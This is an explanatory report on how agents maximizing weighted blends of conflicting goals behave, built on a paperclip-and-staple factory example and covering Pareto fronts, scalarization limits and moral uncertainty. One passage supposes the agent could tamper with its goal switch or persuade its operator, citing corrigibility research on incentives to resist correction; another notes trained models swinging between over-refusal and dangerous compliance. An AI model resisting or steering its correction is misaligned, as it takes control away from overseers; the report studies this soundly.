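# How an agent behaves when it maximizes a weighted blend of conflicting goals

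## What it means to maximize a blend of goals

A blend of goals is a single goal that adds up several goals, each multiplied by a weight. Decision theorists and AI researchers use blends when an agent (anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, firm or program) must act before anyone has settled which of several conflicting goals it should serve. The goal may be unsettled because nobody knows yet which one is right, or because people have kept the power to change it.

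Older theory mostly assumed that an agent's goal would not change. Skalse and Shovelain's *Updating Utility Functions* describes a "classical" picture in which an AI has one goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips in existence, that somebody writes into its source code as an equation. The AI then takes whatever actions it expects to yield the most paperclips. Skalse and Shovelain argue that people cannot write down what they want in that form, and that a wrong equation would be catastrophic in a sufficiently competent machine. This problem motivates the interest in agents whose goal can still improve after they start work.

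### Utility, policies and the blend

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction from Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example in which an apple is worth 1 to the agent, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take the agent's apple and toss a fair coin, giving one orange in return for heads and three plums for tails. The expected utility of the offer is the sum of each result's value times its probability, or 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth 1, so the agent should trade.

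An agent that acts over time chooses a policy rather than a single act. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a policy as a rule, possibly with some randomness, that picks the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. A policy together with a model of the world gives a probability for every possible course of events. The expected utility of a policy π, written E[U | π], is the average utility of these courses of events, weighted by their probabilities.

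Why should anyone expect an agent to maximize this quantity? The classic answer is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine restates. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, never prefers in a circle, does not reverse its preferences abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and keeps the same preference when both gambles are mixed in equal proportion with a third. Then it behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. (Levine also points out that the theory assumes unlimited computing power, which no real agent has.)

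The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are settled. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) distinguish uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about one's own values, and observe that the standard arguments for expected utility assume stable values. The formula can directly account for doubt about whether it will rain, but not for doubt about whether rain is good.

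A blend is the simplest way to make it fit. Take the candidate goals U1, U2 and so on, which this account will call component goals, give each a weight between zero and one so that the weights sum to one, and maximize

U = p1·U1 + p2·U2 + … + pn·Un.

A weighted blend has a fixed list of component goals, and only the weights can change. London and Mohseni attribute a model of this sort to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who treated inquiry into one's values as a search for the right weights among fixed values. They think inquiry can alter the values themselves. A blend can't accommodate that kind of change, because a goal that isn't on the list has no weight to raise.

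### A factory with a switch

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which an agent manages a factory that can make paperclips or staples. One component goal, U1, scores the day's paperclips from 0 to 10 and ignores staples. The other, U2, scores the day's staples from 0 to 10 and ignores paperclips. At noon a switch sets which goal counts for the day. The resolution is the moment when the agent learns which goal that is.

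The agent chooses among three policies, and for now we assume it cannot refit the plant later. It can make only paperclips, which scores 10 on the paperclip goal and 0 on the staple goal, written (10, 0). It can make only staples, which scores (0, 10). Or it can run a mixed factory that scores the same on both goals, (c, c). The value of c depends on the plant. If the two products can share wire and machinery, c might be 8; if every changeover takes an hour, it might be 3. The two single-product policies are specialist policies, because each is the best policy for one component goal. If c is below 10, the mixed factory is a compromise policy, which is best for neither goal but of some use to both.

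Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, routinely give a policy one score per goal and combine the scores in a weighted sum. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) calls linear weights "ubiquitous" in the field. With a weight of 0.7 on paperclips and 0.3 on staples, the paperclip policy is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, the staple policy is worth 3, and the mixed factory is worth 0.7c + 0.3c = c.

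### What a weight can stand for

The 0.7 in that sum could mean three quite different things, and the arithmetic is the same for all of them.

The weight on a goal could be a credence, the agent's degree of belief that the goal is the right one. In the factory example, the owner has wanted one product all along, and the switch only reveals which. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal in *Learning What to Value* has this form. According to LessWrong's page on *value learning*, Dewey would give an agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what the agent has observed. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent for which cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if it was the other way round. That agent has a reason to study political history, but its goal is stable and depends on a fact it is unsure of.

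The weight on a goal can also be the probability that somebody will switch that goal on. That person has not decided yet, so there is no decision for the agent to be right or wrong about. The Alignment Forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes an agent with two goals and a button that people can press at one particular time. Until then the agent optimizes the average of the two goals, and afterwards it optimizes whichever one the button has selected. The weight in that design can be the actual probability of a press, but the designer can also fix it at one half or any other value, however likely people are to press the button.

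Finally, the weight could be a trade-off set by a designer, with no switch involved. The owner wants some of both products, and 0.7 is how much a point of paperclips matters relative to a point of staples. Developers of language models routinely set weights like this. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a training method for models that handle both text and images, whose reward gives weight 1.0 to safe answers, 0.3 to a penalty for refusing harmless requests, 0.2 to helpfulness and 0.05 to keeping the number of clarifying questions down. Those weights add up to 1.55, and dividing them all by 1.55 gives safety a weight of about 0.65 without changing any choice. The developers chose the weights for their effect on the trained model's behavior, not because they were 65 percent confident that safety is the right goal. When they gave safety and the refusal penalty roughly equal weight,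 the model swung between refusing too much and complying with dangerous requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models on a composite safety reward, reports a similar search. Uneven ratios such as 1:4:1 between three of the reward's terms made training unstable and final scores worse, so the developers settled on 1:1:1.

(A training reward is not quite the same thing as a goal, though. Levine warns that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as what it pursues afterwards, especially in situations unlike its training. So these systems illustrate how designers choose weights. They are weaker evidence about how a true maximizer of a blend would behave.)

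These meanings differ in how the weight changes over time. A credence changes with evidence and goes to one or zero when the question is resolved. The probability of a switch also ends at one or zero, but until then it depends on what people decide, which the agent's own conduct may influence. A designer's trade-off stays fixed because there is no open question to resolve. Planning methods already reflect this difference. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that when the weights are known at planning time, the planner produces one policy and executes it. When they become known only later, the planner has to prepare several policies for a person or system to choose from at that point.

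### An agent that can never learn the answer

Now suppose the switch is sealed and nobody will ever read it. The agent is unsure which goal counts and will stay unsure. How should it act?

Write out the value of a policy π, with one term for each way the answer could turn out:

p1·E[U1 | π, goal 1 counts] + p2·E[U2 | π, goal 2 counts].

If the agent never gets any news of the answer, it cannot do one thing when goal 1 counts and another when goal 2 does. If, in addition, the answer has no other effect on events, the same things happen in the factory either way, and the conditions after the commas drop out. What remains is p1·E[U1 | π] + p2·E[U2 | π]. An average of a sum is the sum of the averages (this is linearity of expectation), so that equals

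E[p1·U1 + p2·U2 | π],

which is the expected utility of π for an agent that has one goal, the blend, and no doubts about it. The two agents rank every policy identically. No observation of their conduct could tell them apart.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Supervised Reward Inference*, for agents that collect rewards over many time steps. It extends a result that Ramachandran and Amir obtained for small, tabular problems in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The proof swaps the order of two averages, one over possible reward functions and one over possible courses of events, then moves the average over reward functions inside the sum over time. This requires total reward to be bounded. The more important condition, which is easy to overlook, is that the probability of a given reward function must be independent of the course of events. This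 means that the agent's observations give no evidence about its reward function, and its actions don't make any reward function more likely.

In Arbital's example, someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box and then destroys the coin. The agent's utility function is U1 in worlds where the coin came up heads and U2 in worlds where it came up tails. If the agent thinks it can never find out which, it will behave from then on as if it had the single, certain utility function 0.5·U1 + 0.5·U2. Arbital concludes that uncertainty about goals functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

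So uncertainty about its goal does not by itself make an agent cautious. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a short forum post, argues that however uncertain an agent is, it will just maximize the mixture if it expects no future observation to change its mind. According to the post, caution should depend on expected information gain, which is roughly how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. The claim about agents that don't expect to learn follows from the derivation above, but the post offers only as an intuition the claim that agents that do expect to learn will act more conservatively.

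A related hope is that an agent will at least set something aside for the less likely goal. *How to model uncertainty about preferences* calls for an agent that is 60 percent sure it should make paperclips and 40 percent sure it should promote human flourishing to save some of the universe for flourishing, even if it will never learn more. Maximizing a blend does not guarantee this, because the agent serves the less likely goal only where doing so raises the weighted sum.

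### Averaging goals is not tossing a coin

It is easy to confuse a blend with a lottery between goals. Imagine a second manager who tosses a fair coin in the morning, then runs the factory all day as a pure paperclip maximizer or a pure staple maximizer. Here are the options with equal weights on the two goals:

| Policy | Paperclip score | Staple score | Value under the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
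| Paperclips only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Staples only | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed factory | c | c | c |
| Coin toss between the specialists | 10 or 0, average 5 | 0 or 10, average 5 | 5 |

The coin-tossing manager never builds the mixed factory, however good it is, because it isn't the best choice under either goal the manager might adopt. If c is 8, the blend maximizer builds the mixed factory and scores 8 wherever the switch ends up, while the coin tosser scores 10 or 0, depending on whether the toss matches the switch. If c is 3, the blend maximizer also rejects the mixed factory and picks a specialist policy.

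A blend maximizer never strictly prefers a toss between two policies to the better of the two, because the value of the toss is an average of their values. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, making paperclips is worth 6 and making staples is worth 4. A toss that matches the weights, choosing paperclips six times in ten, is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. This is 0.8 less than making only paperclips, though the toss may seem a fair response to a 60/40 doubt. The blend maximizer is also indifferent to spread. With equal weights and c at exactly 5, it is indifferent between a mixed factory that is certain to give each goal 5 and a toss that is certain to leave one goal with nothing.

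All these sums assume for now that a point of paperclips and a point of staples are the same size, although *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* points out that rescaling one goal changes the blend.

The factory is a harder case than the sealed coin in two ways. First, the agent will see the switch at noon, so once it is free to refit the plant, its afternoon plan can depend on the switch's position, and keeping wire in stock until then may be worth more than using it. Second, the agent might be able to reach the switch or persuade its operator, and then its actions could affect the weights. Arbital's *Utility indifference* specifies an agent that should preserve such a switch and want neither to cause nor to prevent its use. This is part of what *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls being "corrigible", which means cooperating with what an AI's creators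 regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist. We therefore need to find out what an agent that maximizes a blend does before noon and whether it leaves the switch alone.

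## When a blend picks a compromise and when it picks one goal

An agent that maximizes an equally weighted blend of paperclips and staples builds the mixed factory if the factory scores 8 on each goal, and rejects it if the factory scores 3 on each. A drawing shows why, and shows which compromises the agent wouldn't choose whatever the weights. For now the switch stays sealed, so the agent learns nothing about which goal counts.

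### Policies as points

Each policy is a point on a graph, with its paperclip score on the horizontal axis and staple score on the vertical axis. The paperclip policy is at (10, 0), the staple policy at (0, 10), and the mixed factory at (c, c). One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. The mixed factory is on the front even if c is only 1, because the paperclip policy yields fewer staples and the staple policy yields fewer paperclips.

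If p is the weight on paperclips, all the points with the same blended value v lie on a straight line, p·x + (1 − p)·y = v. Maximizing the blend means sliding this line away from the origin, without turning it, until it is about to leave the last available point. The region inside a string stretched tightly around all the points is their convex hull. The line always leaves the points at a corner of the string or along one of its straight stretches, never in a dent behind it. According to *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), straight lines of equal blended value cannot be tangent to the dented parts of a front.

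In standard terminology, an option is "supported" if it is best under some set of positive weights (Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues, 2021, *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*). An unsupported option can be on the Pareto front even though no set of positive weights makes it best.

These facts come from research on multiple objectives, but they also apply to an agent with a sealed switch, because its uncertainty about its goal works just like a set of weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* credits White and Kim with using this equivalence in 1980 to treat a problem with several objectives as a problem with one hidden objective.

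### The threshold for a compromise

The mixed factory is worth c under any weights, and the better specialist policy is worth 10 times the larger weight. So the agent builds the mixed factory only if c exceeds 10 times the larger weight. At equal weights the threshold is 5, so the agent accepts c = 6 and refuses c = 4. With a weight of 0.9 on paperclips the threshold is 9, so an agent that is nearly sure of its goal compromises only if c is close to the 10 that a specialist achieves on its own goal.

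An uneven compromise must also beat the best single-goal policy, but it can do so more easily than an even one. With a weight of 0.7 on paperclips, a factory that scores (9, 3) is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2, which beats the 7 of the paperclip policy. A factory that scores 6.5 on both goals has a larger total output but is worth only 6.5, so it loses to the paperclip policy.

At c = 4, the agent rejects the mixed factory. The line between the two specialists passes through (5, 5), so the mixed factory's point, (4, 4), lies below it. A fair coin toss between the specialists gives each goal 5 in expectation, so by that measure the mixed factory is worse for both goals.

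People sometimes want a compromise that no weighted sum would pick. In an example from the survey, a mine owner chooses among three sites. Two each hold a different mineral, and the third holds both but in smaller quantities. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no weighting of the two quantities would rank it first. According to the survey, this owner is not using a weighted sum, whether or not the owner realizes it.

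Even someone who cares only about the losing goal can have reason to favor the blend, if they judge it before learning which goal will lose. *When Goodharting is optimal*, a forum post, describes a robot that earns reward for each turn in the left square under one candidate goal and in the right square under the other. If the left goal is even slightly more probable, the robot stays on the left forever. But if either goal is equally likely to turn out more probable, someone who cares only about the right square and doesn't yet know the outcome should approve of a robot that always serves the more probable goal, because the "fair" alternative of going back and forth wastes turns moving between the squares.

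I find this argument convincing for symmetric goals. As the post points out, it fails if the true goal is systematically likely to receive a low weight. For example, a method that favors simple goals will tend to give too little weight to the complicated thing people actually want. Someone who cares about the true goal then has good reason to object in advance.

### How a blend can serve every goal badly

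Suppose the factory has n products and n equally weighted goals, with a specialist policy for each goal that scores 10 on that goal and 0 on the rest. Each specialist policy has a blended score of 10/n. A compromise that scores c on every goal has a blended score of c, so it beats the specialists when c exceeds 10/n. This threshold is 5 with two goals but only 1 with ten, so a compromise that scores 1.1 on each of ten goals beats every specialist.

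So the agent can knowingly choose a policy that achieves 11 percent of what was possible on every goal in its list. This isn't a mistake by its own standard, because the compromise has an expected score of 1.1, while any specialist policy has an expected score of 1 and a nine in ten chance of scoring nothing on the goal that counts. The agent does poorly because it doesn't know which goal counts, and it would score 10 if it did.

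The opposite failure is also possible, and it can be much larger. Bazgan and colleagues construct a case in which a balanced option does very well but no blend selects it. In a version with ten goals, each of ten specialist options scores 1,000 on its own goal and 0.1 on the other nine, while the balanced option scores 100 on everything. At equal weights, a specialist totals 100.09 and the balanced option 100. Maximizing the blend therefore means scoring a thousand times lower on nine goals to gain 0.09 on the weighted total. Unequal weights only increase the best specialist's lead. Raising the 1,000 can make the loss on the nine neglected goals as large as one likes.

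When the goals are numbers to minimize, Bazgan and colleagues find that the damage has a limit. For any option scored on two such numbers, some set of weights leads to an alternative that is no higher on one and at most slightly more than twice as high on the other. I think this is because a disaster on one goal adds a very large term to a sum being minimized, which the agent has to take into account, whereas it only removes a term from a sum being maximized.

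The agent can always specialize in the most heavily weighted goal, scoring 10 on it and at least 0 on the others, so whatever it chooses must have a blended value of at least 10 times the largest weight. A weighted average can't exceed its largest entry, so at least one goal must also score that much. That minimum is 5 with two equally weighted goals and 1 with ten.

This floor doesn't determine which goal that will be. Suppose three goals have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and one available policy scores (0, 10, 10). That policy is worth 6, while specializing in the heaviest goal is worth 4, so the agent leaves the heaviest goal with a score of 0. A particular goal is guaranteed a score above 0 only if its weight p is above one half. If no goal can score more than 10, the others contribute at most 10(1 − p) to the total. The heaviest goal must supply the rest of the floor, so it scores at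 least 10(2p − 1)/p, which is 3.3 at a weight of 0.6 and 7.5 at 0.8.

### When the agent can divide its resources

A real factory manager could split a stock of wire in any proportion rather than choose among three fixed plants. Suppose the agent can do the same, and let s be the share of wire that goes to paperclips. Whether the agent compromises or puts all the wire into one goal then depends on how fast each goal's score rises with its share.

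Take diminishing returns first, with a score of 10 times the square root of the share. The agent maximizes

p·10√s + (1 − p)·10√(1 − s).

At the best split, moving a little wire from one product to the other changes nothing, which requires p/√s = (1 − p)/√(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

At p = 0.5 the agent splits the wire evenly and each goal scores 7.1. At p = 0.8 the paperclip goal gets 0.94 of the wire and scores 9.7. The staple goal still scores 2.4, because the first small amounts of wire raise its score a lot. The blended value is 8.2, slightly above the 8 from making only paperclips. On the drawing, the possible splits trace a quarter circle of radius 10. The curve bulges outward everywhere, so a sliding line can touch it at any point, depending on p.

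With constant returns, where the score is 10 times the share, the quarter circle becomes a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The agent then gives all the wire to the heavier goal, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. With increasing returns, such as a score of 10 times the square of the share, the curve bends inward and an even split scores only 2.5 on each goal. The agent again gives all the wire to the heavier goal, and at equal weights it picks one of the two extremes.

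Diminishing returns don't always guarantee the lighter goal a share. The square root does, because its slope is infinite at zero, so the first scrap of wire is always worth sending to the lighter goal. If each goal instead scores 10 × (1.5·share − 0.5·share²), returns still diminish, but the score rises at a rate of 15 for the first scrap of wire and 5 for the last. A heavier goal with weight p then gets all the wire once 5p is at least 15(1 − p), which means p is at least 0.75.

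*When Goodharting is optimal* explains people's fear of single-minded optimizers mainly in terms of diminishing returns. If the robot's reward for a square shrinks even very slowly with the time it has already spent there, the robot keeps returning to both squares, however unequal their probabilities. According to the post, people know that their own values have diminishing returns too. They would not trade all the fun in the universe for twice as much friendship. But the candidate goals in their models are usually linear, and maximizing a blend of linear goals leads to extremes.

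The suggested remedy is to write the diminishing returns into the component goals. A commenter on the post objects that their exact shape may be hard to infer, and that shape matters a great deal in the factory example. If the square root is replaced with the power 0.9, so that returns diminish only slightly, the lighter goal's share of the wire at p = 0.8 falls from 6 percent to about one part in a million.

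### Sudden jumps as the weights shift

When a front has corners, small changes in the weights can cause large changes in policy. If c is 6, the agent makes only staples while the weight on paperclips is below 0.4, runs the mixed factory between 0.4 and 0.6, and makes only paperclips above 0.6. Raising the weight from 0.59 to 0.61 therefore drops the staple score from 6 to 0. If c is 4, the agent switches directly from all staples to all paperclips at 0.5.

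The blended value changes only gradually as the weight passes the point where the agent switches policies. At a weight of 0.6, the mixed factory and the paperclip policy are both worth 6, and at 0.61 the paperclip policy is worth 6.1. A small error in the weights therefore barely lowers the blended value, but it may leave one goal completely unmet. This makes the blended value a poor warning sign for anyone who sets the weights.

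*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies agents that act step by step and optimize long-run averages. If the agent may randomize, the achievable averages fill a solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a policy without randomness. Policies at neighboring corners differ in what they do in exactly one state, so an agent can jump from one corner to the next by changing its decision in that state.

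At the tipping point, the weighted sum doesn't determine the agent's behavior. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, note that a whole face of the solid can be optimal at once. They replace the weighted sum with a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule. The Tchebycheff rule multiplies each goal's shortfall from an ideal score by that goal's weight, then judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall. They prove that the smoothed rule has exactly one best set of scores for any positive weights. These scores also change continuously with the weights if every weight stays above some fixed minimum.

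Continuity lowers blended value, as the factory example shows. Suppose the agent can make only paperclips or only staples, or randomize between them, and take (10, 10) as the ideal. Under the plain Tchebycheff rule, the agent makes paperclips with probability p, so its behavior doesn't jump suddenly as p changes. At p = 0.6, the expected scores are 6 and 4. This is the weight-matching toss described earlier, and a blend maximizer rejects it because its blended value is 0.8 below the maximum.

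### Why trying more weights does not help

Engineers often map a front by maximizing the weighted sum for many sets of weights, then let a person pick from the results. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained why this method misses the parts of the front that sag inward, and why evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced results even on a front that bulges outward.

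The quarter circle shows the second weakness, which is that equal changes in weight can move the scores by unequal amounts. Moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the scores from (7.1, 7.1) to (8.3, 5.5). Moving it from 0.9 to 1 moves them from (9.9, 1.1) to (10, 0), a little over half the distance. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found the same bunching near the ends of an outward-bulging test front. On an inward-sagging one, the weighted sum selected only the two endpoints and skipped the balanced compromise. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of where to place material in a structure, concludes that sampling more weights cannot fix these limits.

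Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that designers should build systems that produce a set of policies approximating the whole Pareto front. They found that combining the rewards into one number has fundamental limits as a way of producing that set.

This distinction matters only if the goals conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which describes a method for evolving the software around an AI agent, makes this point about its own benchmarks. On one of them, the Pareto front held two designs in early generations. By the last generation, a single design was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have picked it.

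### What randomizing changes

*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* restates the 2008 limit precisely: linear weights cannot find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie where the front curves inward. The word "deterministic" matters because an agent that may randomize between policies can reach the straight line across any such curve. The coin toss reaches (5, 5), and other probabilities reach the other points on the line between the specialists.

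Alternating between actions can have much the same effect. The survey adapts an example from White in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two goals. Alternating between the two extreme actions scores higher on both goals than always taking the balanced one, provided that each step counts for more than half as much as the step before.

The survey concludes from results like these that if the agent may randomize, a planner needs only the policies that are best for some weighted sum, because mixing them provides every other worthwhile trade-off. This holds even when the person choosing among the trade-offs has nonlinear preferences. Luo and Pappas add that with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough for any rule that always favors raising one score without lowering the others.

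A blend maximizer gains nothing by randomizing. In some settings, randomizing may also be inappropriate, according to the survey, such as when it means flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment.

### Expected scores and single runs

Each point in the drawing shows a policy's average scores. As the patient example shows, this assumes that averages are the right way to judge a policy. The toss is at (5, 5), but no day at the factory ends with a score of 5 on both goals. We could instead judge a policy by how each run turns out.

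A blend gives the same result whether the owner scores the average outcomes or scores each run and then averages, because expectation is linear. With any nonlinear rule, the two methods can give different results. Suppose the owner multiplies the two scores together, as one well-known bargaining rule does with each side's gains, and c is 4. Scoring the averages gives the toss 5 × 5 = 25 and the mixed factory 4 × 4 = 16. Scoring each run gives the toss zero every time, because one of its two scores is always 0, while the mixed factory still gets 16.

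The survey recommends scoring the averages when the same user will run a policy many times and the results accumulate. If each run matters separately, as it does for a patient who goes through treatment once, it recommends scoring each run.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third possibility, applying the rule at every time step and summing the results. They argue that one problem may need all three. Their example is a month's work schedule for three employees who handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, the dose accumulated over a month does a second kind of harm, and average exposure over many months does a third. In their numerical version, the best schedule depends on how harm is scored. If harm were proportional to dose, the same schedule would be best under all three ways of scoring.

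An agent waiting for one switch is closer to the patient than to a business that processes thousands of similar jobs, because the switch will select one goal and the owner will get one result. An owner who would find a day without any staples intolerable can build that into the staple goal by having it score zero staples as a catastrophe, and the blend will then include that score. However, this protects staples only in the cases where the staple goal turns out to count. An owner who wants some of both products whichever goal is selected has a preference about the combination of scores, and no setting of the weights can express that.

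### What a single reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, for a large class of problems, a designer cannot avoid the problem by replacing the blend with a cleverer single reward. They consider ordinary rewards, which assign a number to each action in each state regardless of earlier history. If any such reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several goals, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

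This excludes many rules that people might prefer to a blend. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can reproduce any of these:

- maximizing the score of whichever goal does worst;
- maximizing one goal and using the next only to break ties;
- maximizing the number of goals that reach a set threshold;
- maximizing one goal on condition that another reaches a threshold.

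A rule similar to the worst-goal rule appears in planning when an agent is uncertain how its environment works. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two ways to score a policy across several candidate models of the environment. A planner can take a weighted sum of the policy's results under each model, or it can use only the worst result.

The theorem is about rewards that rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that it is easy to meet a weaker standard, which only requires the desired policy to rank first, because some reward does this for any fixed, nonrandom policy. The factory's designer could therefore reward the mixed plant directly, even at c = 4, but only after working out by other means that the mixed plant is the right choice. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger standard because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so a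 reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

They describe their theorem as an analogue of a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi considered a group that has a utility function, as does each of its members. If the group values two gambles equally whenever each member gets the same expected utility from both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

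In the factory, Harsanyi's condition requires indifference between a plant that is certain to score (5, 5) and a fair coin toss between the specialists. If you accept that, a blend follows. Many people would prefer the certain plant, and in doing so they reject the condition rather than make an arithmetic error. I think this is the main disagreement about blends when no more information is coming. Geometry can't settle it, because it only shows which options a blend will refuse.

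Skalse and Abate also prove that ordinary rewards typically can't express instructions about what an agent *could* do rather than what it does. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An order to keep the factory able to switch to making staples at any time, even if it never makes one, is an instruction of this kind.

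## Averaging over moral theories

Philosophers debate a version of the blend in which the component goals are moral theories and the weights are a person's credences in them. They call it maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, observed that people often treated this rule as the default but had offered little positive argument for it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, make the case at book length. It has three premises:

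1. A person should handle uncertainty about morality in the same way as uncertainty about facts.
2. When the facts are uncertain, a person should maximize expected utility.
3. The theories in question assign amounts of choiceworthiness that the person can compare.

If all of these are true, the person should choose the option with the highest credence-weighted total.

### Why moral doubt might work like factual doubt

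The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case in which the right choice is one the chooser knows is not the best. In the version that MacAskill and colleagues use, a doctor named Susan thinks her patient is equally likely to have condition A or condition C, and she can't find out more. Drug A cures condition A but kills a patient with condition C. Drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either condition. If a full cure is worth 10, a near cure 9 and death 0, drug B is worth 9 and the other two average 5 each. Susan knows one of the other drugs would be better for this patient, but it would be reckless to guess which. She is in the same position as the factory's manager when c is 9.

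In the moral version, Susan knows all the facts. She has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her with a disability, at a welfare of 50, or cure Charlotte completely, at a welfare of 100. Splitting it would save both, at a welfare of 49 each. Susan is sure that welfare should be summed across individuals, but she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare.

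| Option | Value if only humans count | Value if both count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is not the best option under either theory, but it falls only 1 point short of the best if only humans count and 2 points short if both count equally. Each of the other options could fall 50 points short. Splitting has the highest average as long as Susan's credence that both count equally is between about 2 and 96 percent.

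These cases show that it can make sense to hedge, but not that averaging is the right way to do it. To support averaging, MacAskill and colleagues argue that what a person is unsure about doesn't normally affect how they should act on their doubt. Basic moral truths are necessary truths, but so are truths about the digits of pi. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

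They also describe Sophie, who is sure she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. If different rules applied to the two kinds of doubt, it could be worth a great deal of effort to find out which kind she had before she ordered dinner, which would be strange.

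Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the parallel and hold that people ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires. MacAskill and colleagues reply by adding to Susan's case. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought for longer about the moral standing of chimpanzees. Buying the letter seems clearly sensible. Yet on either theory, the best course is to treat the right patient immediately and keep the $5. The view that Susan should always do what is in fact best therefore can't explain why she should buy the letter.

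The parallel between factual and moral uncertainty doesn't settle which rule should apply to both. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if a risk-averse rule is correct for uncertainty about facts, it is also correct for moral uncertainty. So if someone prefers a plant that is certain to score (5, 5) over a fair coin toss between the two specialists, the parallel gives them no new reason to average.

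### Acting on the favorite theory alone

The main rival in this debate is My Favourite Theory, a rule that Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014. A person who follows it acts on the theory they find most credible. If that theory permits every option, they turn to the next most credible one. They don't need to compare amounts of value across theories, but they never hedge between them. A factory manager who followed the rule would make only paperclips if that goal had a weight of 0.51, even if the mixed factory scored 9.9 on both goals.

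The rule's result also depends on how people divide up theories. Suppose the factory's weights are 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on staples. The manager then notices that the paperclip goal is two goals, differing only on whether bent paperclips count, and gives each a weight of 0.3. Staples are now the favorite, although nothing about the plants has changed. A blend avoids this problem because the two paperclip goals still have a combined weight of 0.6.

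Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues answer that real people would then have only tiny credences in any theory. Their example is someone with a credence of 2 percent in utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare, and 1 percent in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. All 98 versions favor the same option, but under the rule, this person must follow utilitarianism.

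An obvious fix is to choose the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares this rule with its rivals using a dinner order. Kira has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that pigs matter too but clams don't, 10 percent that all animals matter, and 20 percent that eating pork is forbidden outright. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The option most likely to be right is linguine with clams, at 50 percent. Averaging would plausibly select the lentil curry, which is slightly less tasty but not a grave wrong under any of the theories.

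Choosing the option most likely to be right ignores how much is at stake. It also rules out Susan's split, which has no chance of being the best option.

### Rescaling one goal changes the choice

My Favourite Theory avoids the weakest premise in the argument for averaging, which is that theories assign comparable amounts of value. Multiplying all the values in one theory's utility function by the same positive number changes the blend, even though the function still expresses the same preferences, just as a length stays the same whether we measure it in meters or centimeters.

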